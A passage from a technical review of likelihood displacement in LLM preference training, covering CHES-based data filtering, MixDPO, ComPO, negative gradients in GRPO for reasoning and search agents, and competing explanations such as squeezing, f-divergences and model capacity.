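For this dataset, however, a developer could find the useful pairs more simply, without CHES. The judge model had already labeled every response, so the developer could keep only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. If this filter worked equally well, the embeddings would have added nothing beyond the labels. CHES would be more useful for data without such labels.

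The size of the original drop also depends on the training settings. Razin and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times the one in the ranking test, the largest at which the loss still ended below its starting value. In Luo and colleagues' similar experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, DPO lowered the refusal rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Filtering helped there too, which gives some independent support for the direction of its effect.

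### Filtering general instruction data

Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES would improve ordinary instruction following. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested this by training a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback. They kept either 90% or 50% of the pairs according to their CHES scores and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

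| Method | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO on 90%, filtered by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| DPO on 50%, filtered by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| DPO with SFT loss | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| DPOP | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.6% | 7.5% |

Filtering made the answers worse, and removing more pairs made them even worse. Filtering still did better than the three methods that change the loss to protect the preferred response, just as it did better than SFT regularization in the refusal test. But none of the remedies for displacement matched plain DPO.

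At 90%, the length-corrected deficit of 1.2 points could be due to chance, since DPO's standard error is 1.3 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the raw deficit of 2.9 points and for both deficits at 50%, which are all more than twice that error. Other researchers had trained and released the DPO model, so differences in training settings may also account for part of the gap. The choice of score could matter too, because if Pang and colleagues used the original CHES score without length normalization, their filter favored pairs with long preferred responses.

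Displacement on UltraFeedback may be benign, in which case removing the pairs that cause it brings little benefit and discards whatever the model could learn from them. Another possible reason is that the scores go out of date as the model trains. At the usual batch size in these experiments, 128, an epoch on 90% of UltraFeedback takes more than 400 updates, far more than either of Razin and colleagues' tests used. None of these experiments tested whether recomputing the scores during training would help, and none used a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

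Scoring also took longer than DPO training on the full dataset, at 50 minutes compared with about 40 on the same number of GPUs. The difference is probably due to the implementation rather than the method, because scoring, unlike training, does not require a backward pass.

Pang and colleagues' own method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs but trains on them differently. It counts a pair as difficult if the ratings of its two responses differ by less than 0.5, as was the case for 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs. MixDPO first trains the model with DPO on the other pairs, starting with the largest rating gaps, and then with SFT on the preferred responses of the difficult pairs. This raised the length-corrected win rate to 14.4% and the raw win rate to 36.7%. On Arena-Hard, however, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%.

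These gains are weak evidence about embedding similarity, because two responses can have equal ratings and very different content. When Pang and colleagues measured the distance between responses with a separate embedding model, pairs with small rating gaps tended to be further apart. They got a length-corrected win rate of only 8.8% when they used that distance to choose the difficult pairs. They attribute the harm from difficult pairs to displacement, but their DPO curves for the easy and difficult subsets cover only loss, accuracy and margin, which don't show whether the preferred responses became less likely.

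### Cheaper criteria and interactions between pairs

Other work selects pairs without hidden embeddings. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, which for a DPO model is $\beta$ times the margin. Selecting 10% of the data and training on it took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on the full set, so selection can save time overall if it removes enough data. But the reward gap measures how well a model separates two responses, which it can do well even when they share most of their wording.

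*DharmaOCR* (2026), an applied project on models that extract text from images, filtered its preference pairs by the quality scores of the responses, partly to avoid shifts in probability during DPO. It started with every possible pair from five responses to each input, 237,260 pairs in total. It dropped pairs in which both responses were poor but set no upper limit on the quality gap.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between the preferred and rejected responses as an important cause of displacement, but it changes the loss instead of the data. It also reports that DPO lowered the likelihood of preferred responses in a test set. Filtering training pairs by CHES score could reduce this drop only indirectly, through the model's shared parameters.

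Scores computed one pair at a time, such as CHES, do not measure how training on one pair affects another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares gradient steps on single pairs with steps on batches. A step on one pair raised the probability of its preferred response, lowered that of its rejected response and hardly affected unrelated responses. Averaging the gradients of several pairs could produce a different result, which the paper calls semantic spillover and proposes as a cause of displacement. A dataset in which every pair has a low CHES score could still contain pairs whose gradients counteract each other.

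### Learning from close pairs with ComPO

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, propose another way to use pairs that might cause displacement. Their method, ComPO, applies to pairs they call noisy, in which the two responses have log-probabilities within 3 of each other under the reference model, so neither is more than about 20 times as likely as the other. This criterion takes little compute, but it does not measure similarity of content, since two unrelated answers can be equally likely. Chen and colleagues suggest that CHES might identify ambiguous pairs more accurately.

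The model is first trained with DPO on the remaining pairs. ComPO then tries 1,600 or more small random changes to the output layer's weights, each separately. A change succeeds if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely. ComPO adds up the successful changes, subtracts the others, and moves the weights a short distance in the resulting direction. It updates only the entries with the largest values, about 1% of the output layer, and skips the update if 20% or fewer of the changes succeeded.

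This procedure is closely related to the gradient inner product condition. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients with respect to the output layer. A small change $z$ succeeds if $g^+\!\cdot z > 0$ and $g^-\!\cdot z < 0$. Averaged over many random directions, everything cancels except the part along

$$\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+\rVert} - \frac{g^-}{\lVert g^-\rVert}.$$

Before ComPO removes the small entries, its expected direction is therefore the reweighted update that Yuan and colleagues proposed but did not test.

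For small changes, the share that succeed equals the angle between $g^+$ and $g^-$ divided by 360 degrees. Perpendicular gradients give 25%, and the 20% threshold corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, or a cosine of about 0.31, so ComPO skips the pairs with the most closely aligned gradients. Chen and colleagues report the average number of successes for ten pairs, which ranged from 242 to 591. If each pair had the usual 1,600 changes for a Mistral model, three of the ten fell below the threshold, and ComPO's only effect on those three was to filter them out.

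Chen and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and reported these length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without noisy pairs | Followed by ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Dropping the noisy pairs made almost no difference to DPO. ComPO improved all four results using only 100 of these pairs. The gain for Mistral-7B Instruct is less certain than it appears in the table, because 26.2% matches the best of five runs in another experiment with the same settings. Those five runs averaged 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The same model's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, which Chen and colleagues suspect is due to its shorter answers.

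ComPO worked equally well on a Mistral model already trained with DPO on all the pairs. Its benefit therefore seems to come from the additional training rather than from keeping noisy pairs out of DPO. Applying ComPO to ordinary pairs would show whether the noisy ones are needed.

The evidence on displacement itself is limited. In one example, the log-probability of a preferred response under Llama-3-8B Instruct rose from −46.761 to −46.728, while that of the rejected response fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes were in the right direction, but the preferred response's gain of 0.033 is small compared with the average drop of 48 in the log-probability of preferred responses after DPO on the refusal data. Chen and colleagues describe these measurements as a sanity check.

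ComPO also takes a lot of computation for the amount of data it uses. Making 600 random changes to a Mistral-7B model took 50 seconds on 30 A40 GPUs. At that speed, 1,600 changes for each of 100 pairs take about 3.7 hours.

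## Negative gradients in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

Developers usually collect a preference dataset before training, so its rejected responses can be very unlikely under the model. In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a program checks whether they are correct. Squeezing should be weaker on these answers, but embedding similarity could do as much harm as in preference training, because correct and incorrect answers to the same problem often share most of their steps.

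Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for this kind of training. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones a reward of 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $q$ of the answers is correct, the resulting weights, called advantages, are

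$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

A training step raises the log-probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the incorrect ones in proportion to these advantages. With two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, the group has no effect.

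The advantages in a group add up to zero, so GRPO, like DPO on preference pairs, pushes the probabilities of answers up and down with equal total weight. Squeezing can therefore start only at the tokens where the answers diverge.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues, who extended the CHES theory to GRPO, found that correct answers often gain less probability than they should. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a correct answer $y^+$ if

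$$\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

for a small constant $\epsilon \geq 0$. With $\epsilon = 0$, this is ordinary displacement of a single response. A positive $\epsilon$ also covers answers that gain a little.

One experiment used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and problems from the MATH and AIME datasets. For each problem, the researchers sampled eight answers, made one GRPO update on that problem alone, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and then reset the model. With DeepSeek-1.5B, correct answers became less likely on a substantial share of the problems. With the two Qwen models, the probability of many correct answers barely increased.

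Setting the negative advantages to zero made the gains much larger, on some problems several times as large. The negative half of the update therefore caused much of the shortfall, even though the model had just written the incorrect answers itself. On some problems, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's correct answers gained less without the negative half.

Correct answers gained the least probability when the incorrect ones were almost right or gave the right result in the wrong format. In one example, the model must count the odd primes below 30. The incorrect answer follows the same steps as the correct one but leaves out 29, so it counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token of that answer equally, including those in the correct steps.

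Deng and colleagues compute a score for a whole problem that keeps the residual coefficients CHES drops, and this score identified many of the affected problems. Among 57 AIME problems, 5 of the 10 with the highest scores were also among the 10 with the smallest gains, while chance would give fewer than 2. Among 47 MATH problems, the overlap was 6 out of 10. This test is stricter than the CHES experiments, which compared groups of pairs, but neither compared the score with answer length.

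### Weakening the penalty on harmful tokens

The same theory gives a score for each token $l$ of an incorrect answer:

$$s_l = \sum_{i,k} \langle r^+_{i,k},\, r^-_l\rangle\,\langle h^+_{i,k},\, h^-_l\rangle,$$

where $i$ runs over the correct answers and $k$ over their tokens. This is the inner product, in the output layer, between the token's gradient and the summed gradients of the correct answers. It estimates how much pushing down that token lowers the correct answers. In the example with the primes, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to valid steps.

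To decide which tokens to protect, Deng and colleagues calculated, for each correct answer, how strongly its tokens support the group's correct answers on average, and used the lowest average as the threshold. When they removed the penalty from all tokens above it, the correct answers gained more than under GRPO on every problem in the single-update test. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. To first order, removing the penalty from tokens with a positive inner product must help the correct answers, so this test mainly confirms that the output layer is a good guide to the whole network.

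For full training runs, they multiplied the penalty on the selected tokens by $2\,|0.5-q|$, which is zero when half the answers are correct. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Model (training data) | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (MATH) | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (MATH) | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
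| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (MATH) | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (DeepScaler) | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (MATH) | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The weaker penalty did better in all five comparisons, but the differences depend on a small number of problems. Nearly all of the 3B model's gain came from solving one more problem on AIME and five more on AMC, while its scores on the larger MATH500 and OlympiadBench tests fell. The choice of multiplier also mattered about as much as the method. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, two other formulas for the multiplier gave 40.6% and 42.7%.

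The better evidence for choosing tokens selectively is that, without the selection, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy fell below the 41.1% it reached with GRPO. It scored 40.0% when the multiplier was applied to every token of the incorrect answers and 39.8% when it was trained on correct answers alone, although both methods weaken the push against correct answers.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that nearly correct answers provide a much stronger learning signal than random incorrect ones. Discarding them because they cause the most displacement could therefore remove the most useful answers. Protecting only their valid steps from the negative gradient avoids some of that loss.

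### Collapse in search agents

Displacement can do far more damage when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. The training loss covers the model's own text but not the retrieved passages, which remain in the context.

Their theorem applies the earlier analysis to each stretch of text between search results. Penalizing incorrect answers lowers the probability of correct ones most when the model assigns the incorrect answers low probability, which makes their residuals large, and when the embeddings of the two kinds of answer are similar.

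The first condition can reinforce itself. If a correct and an incorrect answer share a token in similar contexts, and that token has only one alternative, the inner product of the residuals grows from 0.08 to 0.72 as the token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4. So as training lowers the probability of both answers, each update against the incorrect one lowers the probability of the correct one more. Deng, Li and colleagues call this loop a death spiral. But the coefficients between correct answers grow in the same way, so low probability magnifies an imbalance without creating it. In their runs, incorrect answers were consistently less likely than correct ones after step 80, which could create the imbalance.

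Four Qwen2.5 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at 3 and 7 billion parameters, all collapsed within 300 training steps, with rewards dropping to zero. In the run examined most closely, the probability of correct answers hardly changed at first while rewards rose, then declined steadily between steps 60 and 120 as rewards kept rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, and the gradients exploded. In tests between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of correct answers on more than half of the questions.

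Entropy also surged before the collapse, while answer length and the number of valid searches stayed nearly constant. Squeezing alone would lower entropy, so it does not describe this failure well.

Deng, Li and colleagues point to two features of search that make displacement worse. Retrieved passages are unlike the model's own writing, and the text that follows them becomes less likely with every round of search. Incorrect answers also increasingly begin with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of them started with a query that retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct answer. The probability of the first query fell faster than that of the text after the first search.

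Shared queries alone can explain why a query's probability stalls better than why it falls. If a fraction $a$ of the correct answers and a fraction $b$ of the incorrect ones begin with exactly the same query, its net weight in the GRPO update is proportional to $a-b$. A query that opens every correct answer and 60% of the incorrect ones is still pushed up, at 40% of full strength. Something else must contribute for its probability to fall, such as the push against similar queries with different wording.

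The proposed fix, LLDS, penalizes lost probability in answers whose advantage is not negative. If a stretch of such an answer has become less likely overall than it was under the copy of the model that sampled it, the penalty applies to the tokens in that stretch that lost probability. Without the penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 kept training stable beyond step 500.

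The next table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering datasets. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second model to estimate the value of each step:

| Model | GRPO | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Base | 31.2% | 30.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 33.6% | 32.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 35.0% | 43.1% | 48.0% |
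| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 39.6% | 38.5% | 48.3% |

The developers of the Search-R1 training system reported the GRPO figures from the best checkpoint before collapse. The 3B base model's result in the last column also required a weaker penalty on the final answer, which encouraged more searches. Without that change, the model scored 36.0%.

These gains are large, but they come partly from being able to train for longer. PPO is more stable than GRPO in this setting, and on the 7B base model LLDS beat PPO by 4.9 points and GRPO by 13.0. A penalty on lost probability would also restrain the model regardless of what caused the collapse. Earlier work attributed the collapse to small differences between the software that samples answers and the software that trains the model. Deng, Li and colleagues object that this does not explain why PPO stays stable. Their account fits PPO better, since a value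 estimate for each step can keep a good query from being penalized when the answer later goes wrong.

### Squeezing and the loss of alternatives

In mathematics, the more common concern is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers too similar. *Anchored Policy Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, attributes this partly to squeezing. Reinforcing one correct step lowers the probability of other valid steps, while penalizing a mistake mostly raises the probability of whichever step is already most likely. A valid alternative with probability 0.001 has less than a 1% chance of appearing in eight samples, so it is rarely reinforced directly. Wang and colleagues argue that the drop in its probability eventually becomes irreversible.

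Their method changes the update for incorrect answers. In place of the usual ratio between a token's current and old probability, it uses

$$\tilde r = 1.05\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - 0.1\,\frac{\sum_{v \in S}\pi_\theta(v)}{\sum_{v \in S}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)},$$

where $S$ contains the reference model's eight most likely tokens, without the sampled token $y$. Lowering $\tilde r$ pushes down the mistake and raises the total probability of these alternatives.

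Wang and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on a single attempt. The second is the share of problems solved at least once in 16 or 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 / 71.9 | 42.7 / 70.6 | 37.8 / 72.9 | 43.6 / 73.4 |
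| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7 / 77.0 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 50.7 / 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.8 / 55.1 | 25.1 / 43.8 | 22.0 / 47.0 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

The anchored method beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removing the second term lowered single-attempt accuracy from 50.7% to 48.9%, about GRPO's level, so the gain comes from the anchor. But GRPO reduced coverage over many attempts only slightly on the Qwen models. On Llama, it reduced coverage by 11.3 points, and the anchor recovered 3.3 of them.

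The anchor also favors likely tokens, because it raises the logit of each token in $S$ in proportion to the token's current probability. If the set holds a total probability of 0.90, a member with probability 0.70 gets a pull of 0.07 and a member with probability 0.01 gets a pull of 0.001. An alternative whose probability is already near zero therefore recovers very slowly here too. The results show that raising plausible alternatives helps, but not whether it helps by countering squeezing or by countering the narrowing that positive updates cause.

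### Training on incorrect answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, did separate the two halves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, using either only the correct or only the incorrect answers among eight samples per problem. The table gives the share of test problems solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts:

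| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

The model trained without reinforcing correct answers came close to GRPO's accuracy on one attempt and exceeded it over 256 attempts. Its entropy stayed near that of the original model, while training on correct answers alone lowered entropy quickly. This suggests that reinforcing correct answers causes most of the narrowing that Wang and colleagues describe. Their own negative-sample baseline on the same model showed the same pattern, scoring 48.6% on one attempt and 77.4% over many, compared with 48.7% and 76.6% for GRPO.

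Qwen3-4B, starting in its mode without extended reasoning, also improved when trained on incorrect answers alone. It reached 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it scores with extended reasoning. Training on correct answers alone did not improve it. Zhu and colleagues added tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the NeurIPS version of the paper.

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by a property of the softmax: lowering the probability of a mistake preserves the model's ranking of the alternatives. Wang and colleagues consider the same property harmful. Whether it helps depends on how good the ranking is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 96.9% of the MATH test problems at least once in 256 attempts, so good alternatives were available.

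The result is also compatible with lazy likelihood displacement, which concerns the probability of particular answers. Suppose a model has ten correct solutions with probability 0.02 each, and after training those ten and thirty other correct solutions have probability 0.01 each. Accuracy has doubled from 20% to 40%, even though each original solution is half as likely as before.

### How much on-policy sampling explains

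There is a simple reason why incorrect answers alone can be enough when the model samples them itself. The cancellation over sampled tokens also holds for whole answers, whose log-probability gradients average to zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

The correct answers' contribution to this sum is therefore the negative of the incorrect answers' contribution, so pushing the correct samples up gives the same update on average as pushing the incorrect samples down. This need not hold for a fixed dataset, because its responses do not follow the model's current probabilities.

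This equality covers only the average update, so it does not explain why the two halves affect diversity so differently, but chance in the sampling can. Suppose two solutions to a problem are both correct and equally likely. Training on correct answers raises the probability of whichever one the model samples, and over many updates one can end up far ahead by chance. Training on incorrect answers does not update on either one. On problems the model cannot solve, training on correct answers makes no updates, while training on incorrect answers keeps making random changes. This may contribute to the decline in performance that Zhu and colleagues observed after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. Keeping the positive half at a tenth of its weight avoided that decline and gave 76.6% on MATH.

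On-policy sampling is not enough to keep training stable, since the search agents also generated their own answers and still collapsed. The average gradient is zero there too, even with retrieved passages in the context. Real training differs from the average because it uses small groups of samples, repeated updates on the same batch and adaptive optimizers. Any of these could let displacement build up.

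Incorrect answers also seem to be useful when they aren't fresh samples from the model being trained. *Harnessing Negative Signals* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of 131,000 reasoning traces written by a teacher model. After SFT on the correct traces, training on both correct and incorrect ones worked better than DPO and brought the model to 83.1% on MATH-500. The SFT stage may have helped by making the teacher's style likely before any negative step. But both stages included correct traces, so a direct test would train the same model on incorrect answers alone, once with fresh samples and once with a fixed set from another model.

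## Where the explanations make different predictions

Likelihood displacement is an observed outcome, and the squeezing effect is only one of its possible causes, though researchers sometimes treat the two as the same thing, as Luo and colleagues do. To tell the causes apart, we need cases in which they predict different outcomes. We also have to consider explanations that don't track how each update changes the model, because some of them predict the same fall in the preferred response's probability.

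### The average change under the reference model

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues gave an argument that needs no gradients. Suppose we sample responses from the reference model and average how much training has changed their log-probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

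The equality is the definition of the KL divergence. The average cannot be positive because $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$ and the ratio inside the logarithm averages to 1 under the reference model. The average is zero only if the two models are identical.

For example, if two responses start at probability 0.5 each and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, their log-probabilities change by +0.59 and −1.61. The average change is −0.51, although one response gained. Any change from the starting probabilities lowers the average log-probability, whatever loss caused it.

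The result applies most directly to on-policy pairs. If both responses are samples from the reference model, their average changes $a^+$ (preferred) and $a^-$ (rejected) must satisfy $(a^+ + a^-)/2 = -\mathrm{KL}$. Since $a^+ - a^-$ is the average margin $\bar\Delta$, this gives

$$a^+ = \frac{\bar\Delta}{2} - \mathrm{KL}.$$

If the average margin is 20, the preferred responses gain an average of 5 in log-probability when the KL divergence is 5 and lose 5 when it is 15. The argument therefore allows either outcome for on-policy pairs. It also holds only for fresh samples. Training can raise the probability of the samples in the dataset, as SFT on a model's own answers does, while new samples from the reference model lose probability on average.

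Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged that a fall in the average does not by itself mean that preferred responses become less likely. But developers often run SFT on the preferred responses first. If the reference model then exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses, the average over its samples is the same as the average over preferred responses, so both must fall.

We can see how much depends on this condition by letting the preferred responses follow some other distribution $p$. Their average change is then

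$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The probability of preferred responses rises if training brings the model closer to $p$ and falls if training moves it further away. SFT on preferred responses reduces the first term, which leaves less room for a rise. In *From r to Q*, the probability of preferred responses stayed above its starting level without SFT. The same happened with a related method, contrastive preference learning, in a robotics task that involved picking objects from a bin.

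*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* raises two objections. The model may not match the distribution of preferred responses even after SFT on them, and the probability of preferred responses often falls when the condition clearly fails. Measurements by Ren and Sutherland support the first objection. After SFT, the average log-probability of preferred responses was still only about −90. It would have been 0 if the model had learned to give only the preferred response to each prompt, so it could have risen much further on the training data.

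The argument also cannot explain why some pairs cause more displacement than others, or which responses gain probability. It does explain why displacement should be common after SFT on similar data, and any account based on updates has to be consistent with the argument.

### Divergences that resist displacement

Pipano and colleagues looked for the cause in the penalty from which the DPO loss derives. They replaced the KL divergence with a general f-divergence, which measures the distance between two models as

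$$D_f(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

For the KL divergence, $f(t) = t\log t$. Other choices of $f$ give losses in which $f'(x_1) - f'(x_2)$ replaces the margin, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the factors by which the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses have changed.

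Like DPO, each of these losses also follows from the weaker problem that penalizes only changes to responses in the dataset. Suppose $f$ has its minimum at $t = c$, with $c \le 1$, and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it. If a response in the dataset has more than $c$ times its original probability, moving the excess to the outside response reduces the penalty without reducing the reward. So at the optimum of this weaker problem, every response in the dataset has at most $c$ times its original probability.

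For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, so the log-probability of every preferred response falls by at least 1. This incentive disappears if $f$ has its minimum at $t = 1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. Their example, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and compared its summaries with those of the original model. The comparison included χPO, an earlier method whose $f$ has its minimum at about 0.57:

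| Loss | Minimum of $f$ | Win rate, 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

The order after four epochs matches the theory, and preferred responses lost less probability with SquaredPO than with DPO. But they still lost some with SquaredPO, and the SquaredPO model was barely better than the original.

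SquaredPO may reduce displacement mainly by stopping sooner. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 6 and the preferred one's has not changed. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in these runs, DPO still pushes with 97% of its initial strength, while SquaredPO has practically stopped. Before it stops, SquaredPO does not favor the preferred response. When the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 3 and the rejected one's by 5, it weights the rejected gradient about eleven times as heavily as the preferred one. By the gradient inner product condition, such weights make the preferred response's log-probability more likely to fall.

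The theory of Pipano and colleagues describes an optimum of the weaker problem, but the original problem leads to the same loss and does not require displacement. The solution a model approaches depends on training dynamics, which the theory leaves out. They also proved that displacement resistance is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The predicted fall in probability applies equally to every pair in the dataset, but the pairs with the lowest CHES scores gained probability in the tests by Razin and colleagues.

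### Limited capacity

Tajwar and colleagues suggested that the probability of preferred responses falls when a dataset is large relative to the model's capacity. They based this partly on an artificial problem with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and responses 10 tokens long. When there were many prompts, the lost probability went to responses outside the dataset.

Capacity can affect displacement by changing how much the gradients of different responses overlap. A model with fewer parameters has fewer independent ways to change, so its gradients are more likely to overlap. Tajwar and colleagues proved that if the inner product of the preferred and rejected gradients is zero or negative on average, adding the negative gradient makes preferred responses more likely than training without it. Capacity is therefore one influence on the inner products, not a separate mechanism.

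Limited model capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because the Persona experiment found large drops in the probability of preferred responses when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single pair. Model size also does not predict the effect well, since Mouiche and Bahi measured very different drops in two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset.

The original evidence also has another possible explanation. Tajwar and colleagues saw the probability of preferred responses rise in a Mistral-7B model that was trained with SFT on UltraChat, not on the preferred responses, so DPO could still bring the model closer to them. The identity for a general distribution $p$ allows such a rise at any model size.

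### Five cases that could separate the mechanisms

Gradient asymmetry makes few predictions of its own. A long rejected gradient can lower the preferred response only if the two gradients are sufficiently aligned, so the question is what aligns them. Squeezing and embedding similarity give different answers:

| Case | Squeezing | Embedding similarity | Deciding result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token pair in one context | Preferred rises | Preferred can fall | Preferred fell in the Persona experiment |
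| Similar on-policy responses | Small fall at first | Large fall | Large fall in the refusal experiment |
| Unlikely but dissimilar rejected response | Fall, unless the preferred tokens are already the most likely | Little change | None, though several results count against squeezing |
| Longer SFT before DPO | Larger fall | No clear prediction from CHES | None, because other explanations also predict the larger fall |
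| Where the lost probability goes | The most likely token | Tokens aligned with the difference of the unembeddings | Alignment for single tokens, none for whole responses |

Squeezing cancels for single-token pairs, but the preferred response's probability still falls, so squeezing cannot fully explain displacement. This does not rule out squeezing in longer responses, which Ren and Sutherland's claim was about.

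Squeezing should have little effect on on-policy responses, because the model usually assigns their tokens high probability. Yet in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, preferred responses generated by the models themselves lost probability, while those from other models gained it. Squeezing alone would produce the opposite pattern. The average-change argument fits the result about as well as embedding similarity does, since responses from other models have more room to rise in probability. Comparing similar and dissimilar pairs from the same model, at equal margins and KL divergences, would distinguish between these two explanations.

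No experiment has varied the likelihood of rejected responses while holding their similarity to the preferred ones fixed, and the closest results come from studies with other aims. When Yan and colleagues used dataset solutions as preferred responses and Qwen's solutions as rejected ones, both kinds of response were unlikely, but the probability of the preferred ones rose in both models. Cai and colleagues found that the probability of preferred responses fell by nearly the same amount with the least likely rejected responses as with the most likely ones, so likelihood alone does not determine the size of the fall. The results for unrelated text, however, support a role for likelihood, since Gate-DPO nearly stopped the decline in that text's probability by weakening the gradient on unlikely responses. Similarity within pairs does not explain why DPO lowers the probability of text outside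 them.

Ren and Sutherland observed that the probability of preferred responses falls more during preference training when the model has had longer SFT. This result cannot distinguish between the mechanisms, because squeezing and the gradient inner product condition can both account for it. The average-change argument can too, since SFT brings the reference model closer to the preferred responses.

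Where the lost probability goes should be the clearest test of the competing explanations. In the single-token experiment, the preferred token was usually the most likely one, so squeezing would have kept its probability from falling. Instead, probability moved to tokens that were initially much less likely, such as "Yes" and " no". This supports the explanation based on unembeddings, although Razin and colleagues did not report how well each of these tokens aligned with the update.

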